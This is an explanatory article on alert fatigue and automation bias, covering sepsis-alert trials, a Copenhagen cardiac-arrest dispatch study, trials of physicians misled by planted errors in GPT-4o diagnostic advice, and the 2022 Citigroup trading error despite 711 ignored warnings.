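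Even with TREWS, clinicians were less likely to respond in time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. A large number of admissions had no significant effect, which suggests that alert fatigue, and not just a busy day, contributed to the slower responses. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss correct alerts in the evening and at night, and for patients without the usual symptoms, for whom a doctor has most to gain from a second opinion.

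Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 10,644 patients, or 38% of those they evaluated. Only 5,388 of the confirmed patients met the researchers' later definition of sepsis, which required signs of organ damage. Some of the other confirmations were presumably mistakes, but in other cases early treatment may have prevented the damage.

When doctors prevent the harm that an alert predicted, the alert is counted as false, which makes a useful alert look worse than it is. Suppose 400 patients trigger an alert and 100 of them would develop organ damage if nobody intervened, giving a positive predictive value of 25%. If doctors respond and prevent the damage in 40 of them, only 60 alerts are recorded as true, and the positive predictive value appears to fall to 15%. A hospital can avoid this by running the software silently for a random share of patients, since their outcomes show what happens without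 an alert.

The best-known result for TREWS is lower mortality among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reports this finding from Roy Adams and colleagues, who monitored 590,736 patients. The review of AI in intensive care puts the difference at 3.3 percentage points. This was a cohort study, although the commentary on Epic and TREWS calls it a trial. All the hospitals displayed the alerts, and the clinicians' own decisions determined each patient's group.

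Henry and colleagues found that clinicians more often dismissed correct alerts for patients who were severely ill in other ways, and such patients are more likely to die however their sepsis is treated. A short-staffed ward may both leave alerts unanswered and treat patients slowly. Doctors may also confirm sepsis fastest in patients who are obviously very ill, which would bias the results in the other direction. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the record.

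The same problem affects treatment times. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or left it unanswered. But a doctor who has just entered "sepsis" would naturally order antibiotics next, and might have done so without the alert. Suchi Saria, a senior author of the paper, is affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells such software.

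### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The largest randomised test, the SCREEN trial, used a much simpler method. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues installed an alert on the wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. It appeared when a patient's record showed at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's doctors, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

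The trial had a stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards began with the alert running silently. About every two months, five more wards, in random order, began showing it to staff, until all of them did. According to Critical Care Reviews, the rate of death in hospital within 90 days was 3.2% among 29,442 admissions with visible alerts and 3.1% among 30,613 without. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

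A real benefit can disappear from the raw figures in this design, because most patients without visible alerts come early in the trial and most patients with them come late. Suppose that mortality without alerts is 3% in the early months and 4% in the later ones, and that alerts cut it by 15% throughout, to 2.55% and 3.4%. If 80% of the patients without alerts come early and 80% of those with alerts come late, the overall rates are:

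- without alerts: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 4% = 3.20%
- with alerts: 0.2 × 2.55% + 0.8 × 3.4% = 3.23%.

Something similar probably happened in Saudi Arabia. The pandemic began during the trial, and 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The results therefore had to be adjusted, and the whole reported benefit depends on the statistical model having separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

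The treatment figures are another reason for caution. Of the 4,299 patients with visible alerts, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of the patients whose alerts stayed silent, and 80.8% started new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72.2%. These differences amount to roughly 330 extra patients given early fluids and 370 given antibiotics. A 15% reduction in mortality would mean about 165 fewer deaths, or nearly one for every two extra patients treated, and few treatments are that effective. Faster treatment of patients who would have received it anyway may explain some of the reduction.

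Staff acknowledged about 73% of the visible alerts, but only 14.2% of the patients had a lactate blood test, a standard check for sepsis, within 12 hours. A high acknowledgement rate therefore may not mean that staff acted on the alerts.

Some outcomes were worse with the alerts. After adjustment, the odds were 24% higher for an emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest, 20% higher for starting dialysis and 30% higher for infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common complication of antibiotics. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure or acquired highly resistant bacteria. A hospital that introduces a similar alert would have to track these harms as well as deaths.

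More sophisticated software has not clearly done better in randomised trials. A stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues used two machine-learning models to warn of septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports rates of 39.0% and 38.9% for the trial's main treatment outcome, with no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics. A single-centre trial in Thailand had a better result. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

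Pooled results look more favourable. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 22% lower risk of death with electronic alerts. But the pooled studies measured treatment delays from different starting points, some from arrival and one from the alert, so their results on treatment speed are hard to compare.

### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

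When someone's heart stops, there are minutes to act rather than hours. The emergency dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says, send an ambulance and explain how to give chest compressions. In Copenhagen the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, gave them software that transcribed each call and, every second, estimated the probability of an arrest. If the estimate passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

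Among 169,049 calls, the software identified 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests that ambulance crews had not witnessed, while dispatchers identified 77.5%. The software also raised far more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the arrests dispatchers suspected.

Blomberg and colleagues then randomly showed or hid the alert in calls where the software detected a possible cardiac arrest. Their main analysis covered 654 calls with a confirmed arrest.

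| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. One reason is that the software and the dispatchers mostly detected the same arrests. In calls where the software detected an arrest but gave no alert, dispatchers still recognised 90.5% of them, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, which was more than dispatchers could have achieved even by following every alert. A rough calculation from the table gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible.

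Dispatchers also failed to recognise 22 arrests after the software had alerted them. More than four in five alerts were false, so ignoring one was usually correct. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reasons for its predictions, so a dispatcher could not tell which of the caller's words had triggered an alert. The software could only help when the dispatcher did not already suspect an arrest, and the dispatcher then had to trust an unexplained and usually wrong alert over their own judgement. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

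On average, the software detected an arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher did, early enough to save some time. But dispatchers took 20 seconds to recognise the arrest after seeing an alert, and 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared on calls without one. After an alert, they seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were convinced themselves. The same dispatchers handled both kinds of call, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at handling calls without them, which would hide some of the benefit.

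Following every alert would have identified 54 arrests that dispatchers missed across the two groups. It would also have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many spare ambulances a city has and what else they would be doing. A city that considered it worthwhile could send the ambulance automatically while the dispatcher kept questioning the caller, but the trial did not test that arrangement. No later randomised trial of software that analyses emergency calls appears to have been published.

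### Who should receive an alert

Most alerts go to the nurse or doctor already looking after the patient. That person knows the patient best but has other patients too, and a nurse usually cannot prescribe antibiotics. Who receives the alert seems to matter a good deal. In the TREWS study, the response depended more on the clinician than on the patient or the time of day. Emergency department staff, and clinicians who had recently answered another alert, were each about 22% more likely to respond within three hours.

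Columbia University's SEPTIC trials at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals test who should receive a sepsis alert. Patients who meet simple criteria for widespread inflammation are randomly assigned to one of four groups, in which the alert goes to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* lists 12,284 patients on the wards, and *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists 25,668 more. The emergency trial finished in July 2024, but a May 2026 copy of its registry entry at Syfrah lists only the protocol as a publication.

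Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that predicts general decline, including transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest and death. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and doctor and prompted them to meet and go through a checklist, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. In local testing, only about 20% of the alerts at that threshold were true, and the score identified only about 20% of the patients who deteriorated.

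The Stanford researchers compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. Someone who scores 65 is much like someone who scores 64, except that only the higher score triggers an alert, so the comparison is closer to a randomised one than a simple before-and-after study would be. According to the review that covers Scott's trial, patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest patients, whose scores are much higher.

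RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the same index but sent its highest scores straight to a rapid-response team of critical-care staff who go to patients anywhere in the hospital. Its flagship hospital began testing the index in February 2023 and made it less sensitive before settling on three levels of alert, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. A later study in *NEJM AI* by Thomas Nahass and colleagues covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The share of high-risk stays with a rapid-response visit rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, without a significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

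This arrangement has a clear advantage over a sepsis alert on every ward. Before the change, more than a fifth of patients in the top category died, so the team was responding to people in real danger. The team also had the skills and authority to act at once, and nobody had to persuade a busy colleague to come.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because the study compared periods before and after the change. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the raw improvement came from a change in the patients. The new system also came with staff training and other alerts, and the researchers attribute the result to the whole package. An earlier study of a similar arrangement, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020), found an effect of about the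 same size. It linked a predictive model to rapid-response teams and found a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days of an alert, but it did not randomise patients either.

The New Jersey and Stanford results are hard to compare because rapid-response visits were the treatment in New Jersey but one of the events that staff hoped to prevent at Stanford, where the index was built to predict them along with other signs of decline. The same change in the number of visits could therefore look like success or failure, which is a good reason to judge alerts by deaths or organ failure instead.

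Henry and colleagues object that specialist teams are expensive and hard to extend to many conditions. They would rather make alerts accurate enough for bedside staff to handle. A team that received every sepsis alert on every ward could also tire of them as much as the nurses did.

A trial at Oregon Health & Science University combines the two approaches. Tundra Space's *Hospital-Onset Sepsis Systematic Detection and Structured Interventions*, a registry entry, lists a planned start in October 2026 and a target of 3,700 patients. When a patient's sepsis score passes the threshold, the bedside nurse will get an alert and can either call a critical-care team or decline and give a reason. If the nurse does not answer within a short time, the system will page the team. For the comparison group, the same score will run without sending alerts. The researchers will compare the patients' condition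 five days later, on a scale from discharge to death.

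## Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

A sepsis alert does little more than warn that a patient may be in danger, but a language model such as ChatGPT can give a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for each and the tests to order next. A doctor who misses an error in that advice may treat the wrong disease. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, worked with doctors at hospitals in Lahore to measure the effect of such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes their randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan.

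### Errors planted in three of six cases

All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, read GPT-4o's recommendation for each case. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. Following the wrong advice counts as automation bias only if the doctor could have spotted the error.

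For each case the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave 2 points for the best final diagnosis and 1 for a reasonable one. The trial also reported scores for the final diagnosis alone.

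| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The intervals come from the preprint. The adjusted gaps are larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. With only 22 physicians in each group, some chance imbalance is to be expected.

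These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points, twice the overall gap of 14. NEJM Clinician, a journal publisher's summary service, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The planted errors could not have affected the rest, so the gap among those who consulted it would be around 28 / 0.7 = 40 points.

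On the same assumption, doctors given flawed recommendations still earned about 62% of the marks for the final diagnosis in the cases where the advice was flawed, so they did not simply copy it.

The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect, but it clearly did not remove it.

### Whether the machine was to blame

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu replied that the gap resembles the known effect of wrong information from any source. For example, a referral letter that names the wrong disease can mislead the next doctor. On this reading, the trial measured how suggestible doctors are, and calling the result "automation bias" attributes to machines an effect that any trusted source would have.

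The trial cannot show whether flawed advice misleads doctors more when it comes from a machine, because every participant was offered advice and all of it came from ChatGPT. A direct test would show other doctors the same recommendations word for word, but attribute them to a colleague or a textbook. The test would need both the correct and the flawed versions, because doctors may trust one source more than another even when both are right. If the flawed version lowered scores by the same amount whatever its supposed source, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. A larger drop with the ChatGPT label would point to a bias specific to machines.

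Language models write fluently and with assurance, which could make their errors more persuasive than a colleague's hurried note. A test that used identical text would miss this effect because it would remove the difference in style. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Measuring whether wrong advice did any harm would require a group of doctors who got no advice. Suppose doctors score 70% on a case without advice and 90% with correct advice. If doctors given flawed advice recognised and ignored every planted error, they would score 70% on those cases, 20 points below the group given correct advice. The whole gap would come from missing out on correct advice, because nobody had been misled.

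Other experiments suggest that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. So some of the gap in Pakistan was probably harm from the wrong advice, though this result doesn't show that a human adviser would have done less harm.

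The largest effect comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review of clinical reasoning. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong more often than not after a wrong suggestion.

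Doctors may also be slow to adjust after seeing errors. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites experiments in which physicians accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. The order in which they saw correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect how they treated later suggestions.

For a hospital deciding whether to use a language model, comparing the model's advice with no advice matters more than comparing it with a colleague's. A busy emergency doctor often has no colleague free to ask, and the hospital has to deal with the model's errors whether or not wrong advice from a colleague would be just as persuasive.

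### Errors at their natural rate

Planting errors in half the cases is a sensible way to study how doctors respond to them, but it says little about whether the model helps on balance. Let *B* be the number of points that correct advice adds to a doctor's score, compared with no advice, and *H* the number that wrong advice takes away. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, then

average effect = (1 − *e*)*B* − *eH* = *B* − *e*(*B* + *H*).

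The trial estimates only the sum *B* + *H*, which is about 28 points per case when doctors are free to ignore the advice. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, errors would lower scores by an average of 2.8 points per case. The model would then help overall if correct advice added more than 2.8 points, but the trial cannot show whether it does. The sum may also differ in practice. The researchers chose errors that a trained doctor should catch, whereas a model's own errors may be concentrated in difficult cases, where a doctor is less able to spot them.

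Trials that give one group access to a model and the other only conventional resources measure the overall effect directly, and their results vary widely. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rodman, one of the critics of the Pakistani trial, co-wrote the paper.

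Qazi's group got a very different result in an earlier trial with GPT-4o, also in Pakistan. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore, physicians who used the model scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. The preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a format similar to the later trial's, with 75 minutes for up to six cases and prior training in language models. The training may partly explain why the result differs from Goh's. Another likely reason is that the Pakistani physicians scored much lower without the model and so had more to gain.

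Written cases are easier for doctors in one respect, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. In a real consultation, an early wrong suggestion could also affect which questions the doctor asks, so the evidence against it might never come up. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made spoken suggestions while physicians were questioning the patient, and found some sign of over-reliance.

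A model's natural error rate has to be measured in ordinary use. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined past outputs of a GPT-4o tool at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya. When a clinician clicks a button, the tool reads their notes and suggests diagnoses, tests and treatment. Its error rate depends partly on how complete those notes are.

An evaluation in the emergency department at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, concerns SHAKED, the hospital's language-model system. SHAKED takes structured data from a patient's record and recommends diagnoses and treatment to the doctor. Syfrah has a copy of what appears to be the system's registration. The researchers planned to measure its effect on doctors' diagnostic accuracy and ask the doctors how useful it was. They also planned to run it on old records and compare its recommendations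 with the recorded diagnosis, the decision to admit or discharge, and the length of stay.

The two parts of the plan complement each other. Doctors who treated the earlier patients had not seen the system's advice, so it could not have influenced the diagnoses used to judge the system. But researchers cannot learn from old records whether a doctor would have caught an error. They have to observe doctors using the system. Admission and length of stay, like the outcomes used to judge triage tools, are only indirect tests of a diagnosis.

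### A traffic light for the advice

If doctors accept too much wrong advice, one remedy is to show them which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three of them.

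One group saw only the advice. When physicians in the other group opened it, they first saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Below that was a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families, with a coloured signal. According to Syfrah, the colours worked as follows:

- red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
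- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%
- green if it was 100%, with the standard warnings still shown.

The group with the reminder and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. The registered target was 50 participants. Recruiting more makes a chance finding more likely only if the researchers decided to do so after looking at the results.

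The 7.6 points can't be compared directly with the earlier gap of 14 to estimate how much of the harm the signals undid, because the trials used different models and participants, and the second had no group with error-free advice. The marking may also have differed, because Syfrah lists 18 points for the best final diagnosis, compared with 2 in the plan for the first trial. The second trial tested the reminder and the colours together, so either could be responsible. The colours seem the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure doesn't help a doctor decide which of six recommendations to question.

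Planted errors may also be easier for the signals to detect than natural ones. A model should easily reject an inserted mistake that it would never have made, but models trained on much of the same text can make the same natural mistakes. In an invented example, ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If three other models rate their confidence in a planted error at 10%, 20% and 30%, the signal is red. If they all share a natural error and rate it at 90%, 95% and 100%, the signal is orange, as it would be for much of the correct advice.

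False warnings would also be more common in practice than in the trial. Suppose the signal is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red signals are correct. If only 5% of the advice is wrong, only 30% are, and doctors may start to ignore red signals as they do other alerts. Reasons might help a doctor tell true warnings from false ones, but according to the article on medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

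### What the rules require

The FDA's current, non-binding guidance from January 2026 makes software for urgent decisions more likely to count as a medical device, because professionals have little time to check its advice. The trials in Pakistan suggest that time and access to the evidence are not enough to ensure that doctors catch errors. The physicians had about 12 minutes per case, the relevant facts and other sources to consult, and many still missed errors they were trained to recognise. AHRQ likewise warns that human review of AI output depends on people reviewing it effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

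Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of automation bias. It has no separate rule for urgent decisions, but oversight must suit the system's risks and context of use. Emergency triage systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and diagnostic software that is high-risk because it is a medical device must comply from 2 August 2028. A provider could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with training and an on-screen warning, but the physicians in the first trial had already had 20 hours of training.

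## The 711 warnings on a Citigroup trading desk in 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London dismissed correct warnings about an order. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and instead created one worth $444 billion. Software stopped most of it, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

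Two UK regulators investigated and published detailed accounts, each titled *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises behaviour in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

### A number in the wrong field

That morning a client asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The deal would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares. Because a spreadsheet tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, the trader typed the order straight into the desk's order system, PTE, at 08:54.

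PTE accepts the size of a basket in dollars or in index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large. It consisted of orders to sell 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the size, but only in a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down that morning, and PTE used −1 in place of the missing price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million, and the trader clicked "Execute". The trader showed automation bias by relying on this field when others on the same screen showed the true value. The misleading figure was also avoidable, since a blank field would not have seemed to confirm the order's size.

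### Forty screens of warnings

At 08:56 a box headed "Trade Limit Warning" appeared with 711 messages, made up of 65 hard blocks and 646 soft blocks. The box displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading every message meant going through 40 screens. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and PTE did not require the trader to scroll down first. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list. The hard blocks still cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion.

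The most useful warning was at the bottom of the list. It came from PTE's $100 million soft block on the total value of a basket, but it didn't include the total. According to the PRA, it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." "Wave notional" is the firm's term for that total.

A second box, "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed the 291 remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

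Traders on this desk had reason to treat pop-up warnings as routine. In November 2020 one of them closed a pop-up about limit prices and later explained that the desk often received it because of problems with market data and prices. That time the warning was real, because a software update had wrongly put price limits on the firm's own orders. The orders traded unusually slowly, and Citigroup made a small loss. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, because a single click cleared them all. This would resemble alert fatigue in hospitals.

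Citigroup also had little idea how useful the warnings were. In August 2020 its internal auditors found that managers of other share-trading desks did not check whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE and another system. Unless someone reviews overrides, a firm cannot tell what share of its warnings flag real errors or which limits are so low that they mostly interrupt normal trades.

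Slips are common enough to justify that work. Among 1,000 near misses at one trading organisation, 52% were slips or lapses and 21% were problems in how people and software interacted, according to *Near misses in financial trading*.

### Fourteen minutes of selling

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's automatic trading system. The FCA traced what happened to the whole basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
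|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began to trade, then suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The values are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. CitiSmart spread the pieces of each order over the day in line with usual trading volume, which limited the damage. In nearly 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted.

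Selling began at about 08:56:40. Within six seconds, CitiSmart had generated 284 alerts, one for each order, because each was worth more than $25 million. The alerts went to a screen normally monitored by the Algorithmic Service Desk, where the firm had failed to fill a vacancy over the previous year. That desk was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48 to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually handled clients' orders. The screen showed that all 284 alerts came from one trader, but the covering desk did not escalate them. As share prices fell, its staff were answering clients' questions about the drop, telephoning other trading desks and searching the news for the cause.

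Another team used a system called HALO to watch for disorderly markets across the whole firm. CitiSmart had issued 234 alerts about orders it had suspended for sending messages too quickly, and HALO filtered out 226 of them. The remaining eight covered only a small part of the total value. The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. Combining all 234 alerts into one line, with the trader's name and the total value, would have made the list even shorter without discarding any of them.

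The trader noticed the problem by chance at 09:07, when they opened the firm's risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion and saw a negative one of $800 million, growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering them.

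The main index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the fall "coincided" with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Alerts in the wrong order in 2018

An earlier incident at Citigroup shows more clearly how the sequence of alerts can matter. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares of one company from a rival bank to Citigroup. Citigroup was to enter orders to buy and sell that number of shares at the day's closing price, which the exchange sets in an auction. Because the two orders were equal, they should have had little effect on the price.

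The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order. The rejections appeared as alerts on the Electronic Execution desk's monitoring screen. The software did not rank alerts by value or urgency, or link related orders, so staff worked through the alerts one by one. They reached the rejected purchase, split it in two and entered the larger part, 2 million shares with no price limit, into the auction before it closed. They saw the rejected sale only afterwards.

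The unmatched purchase was about 85% of a normal day's trading in the stock. It pushed up the closing price, but the stock fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

If the software had ranked the alerts by value, the two rejections would have appeared side by side, because they were for the same stock and the same number of shares. The desk might still not have had time to resend both orders, since the second part of the purchase also missed the auction. But staff who knew the sale had been rejected could have held back the purchase, which caused the loss because it went through without the sale. Reordering the existing alerts would have been enough for this, without any recommendation from the software.

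Citigroup's own review similarly called for ranking alerts by value and by whether staff had to resolve them before the auction. The firm also changed CitiSmart to check orders against each exchange's size limit before sending them, which removes the cause of such alerts. A telephone call would have helped too, because the trader had not told the desk about the matching orders.

### What a better display could have prevented

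The 711 messages came from only a few limits. Grouped by limit, with the basket's total at the top, they would have fitted on one screen. The screen could also have stated that the basket was 4,440 times the soft limit, which would be hard to mistake for a routine warning.

The trader might still have missed it. The final confirmation was short and correct, but the trader clicked "OK", perhaps because they had already seen what looked like the right number and thought they had finished checking. On the risk system, by contrast, they were looking for a particular figure and found one with the wrong sign. A warning may work better if it makes the trader compare the order with what they intended, rather than just displaying the right number.

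European regulators now recommend something similar. After the crash, ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, and national regulators reviewed the checks firms make before sending orders. In guidance published in 2026 on the website of the Dutch regulator, AFM, ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. It also recommends that repeated soft blocks trigger an alert to the staff who monitor trading.

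A trader who had to retype the number of units might well have typed 58 million again. If PTE had required the intended value in dollars instead, typing 58 million would have exposed the mistake, because the software could have compared that figure with the value of the orders. The extra typing would take a few seconds, which is little delay for a basket meant to trade over a whole day. If every minor warning required it, though, traders would probably come to do it without thinking.

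Better monitoring could have reduced the loss but not prevented it. CitiSmart sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. Even if the covering desk had noticed the alerts at once, telephoned the trader and got the orders cancelled within three minutes, the firm would have sold about $300 million at that rate, five times the intended amount.

### What only an automatic limit could do

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but the London desk had none. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole basket before any order reached CitiSmart. It would not have relied on the trader's attention, as a redesigned pop-up would.

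However, the $4 billion limit would have needed a total to check, and the soft block could not display one that morning. The final confirmation did display a total, so PTE could evidently calculate it another way. When data is missing, the safe response for a limit of this kind is to block the order.

London did have a hard block on each order in a basket, but at $2 billion it was too high to stop the rest. The firm later cut it to $250 million, but 291 orders just under that limit could still add up to nearly $73 billion, so a limit on single orders cannot replace one on the basket. London also blocked orders above 95% of a stock's normal daily trading volume, but only if they went directly to an exchange. The FCA found that applying the same limit to orders sent through CitiSmart would have stopped every order.

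A total limit of $4 billion would still allow large errors, because it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. An extra zero, for example, would have produced a $580 million basket, which would fall below the limit and probably trigger only soft blocks. The firm could lower the limit, but the client's trade that morning created an exposure of more than $1 billion, so a much lower limit might block legitimate trades. Automatic limits therefore work best for enormous mistakes, and catching smaller ones still depends on a trader reading a warning.

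Automatic limits can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup turned off some duplicate checks in the system that routes orders to exchanges, and a software bug turned off others with them. That May the system sent more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The bug had disabled the check that would have alerted the monitoring staff, and an exchange discovered the problem. The PRA also found that, in a system that quotes prices to clients, traders had changed a size limit about 985 times without the required approval. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit, so it did not reliably restrain the traders.

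### Fines and changes

The two UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total, according to the Bank of England. The FCA's share was £27.8 million and the PRA's was £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that used PTE since May 2013, the month New York introduced its limit. Germany's financial regulator fined a sister company a further €12.975 million (BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024)), and Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses* links that fine to the same sales.

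Citigroup changed its limits within two weeks:

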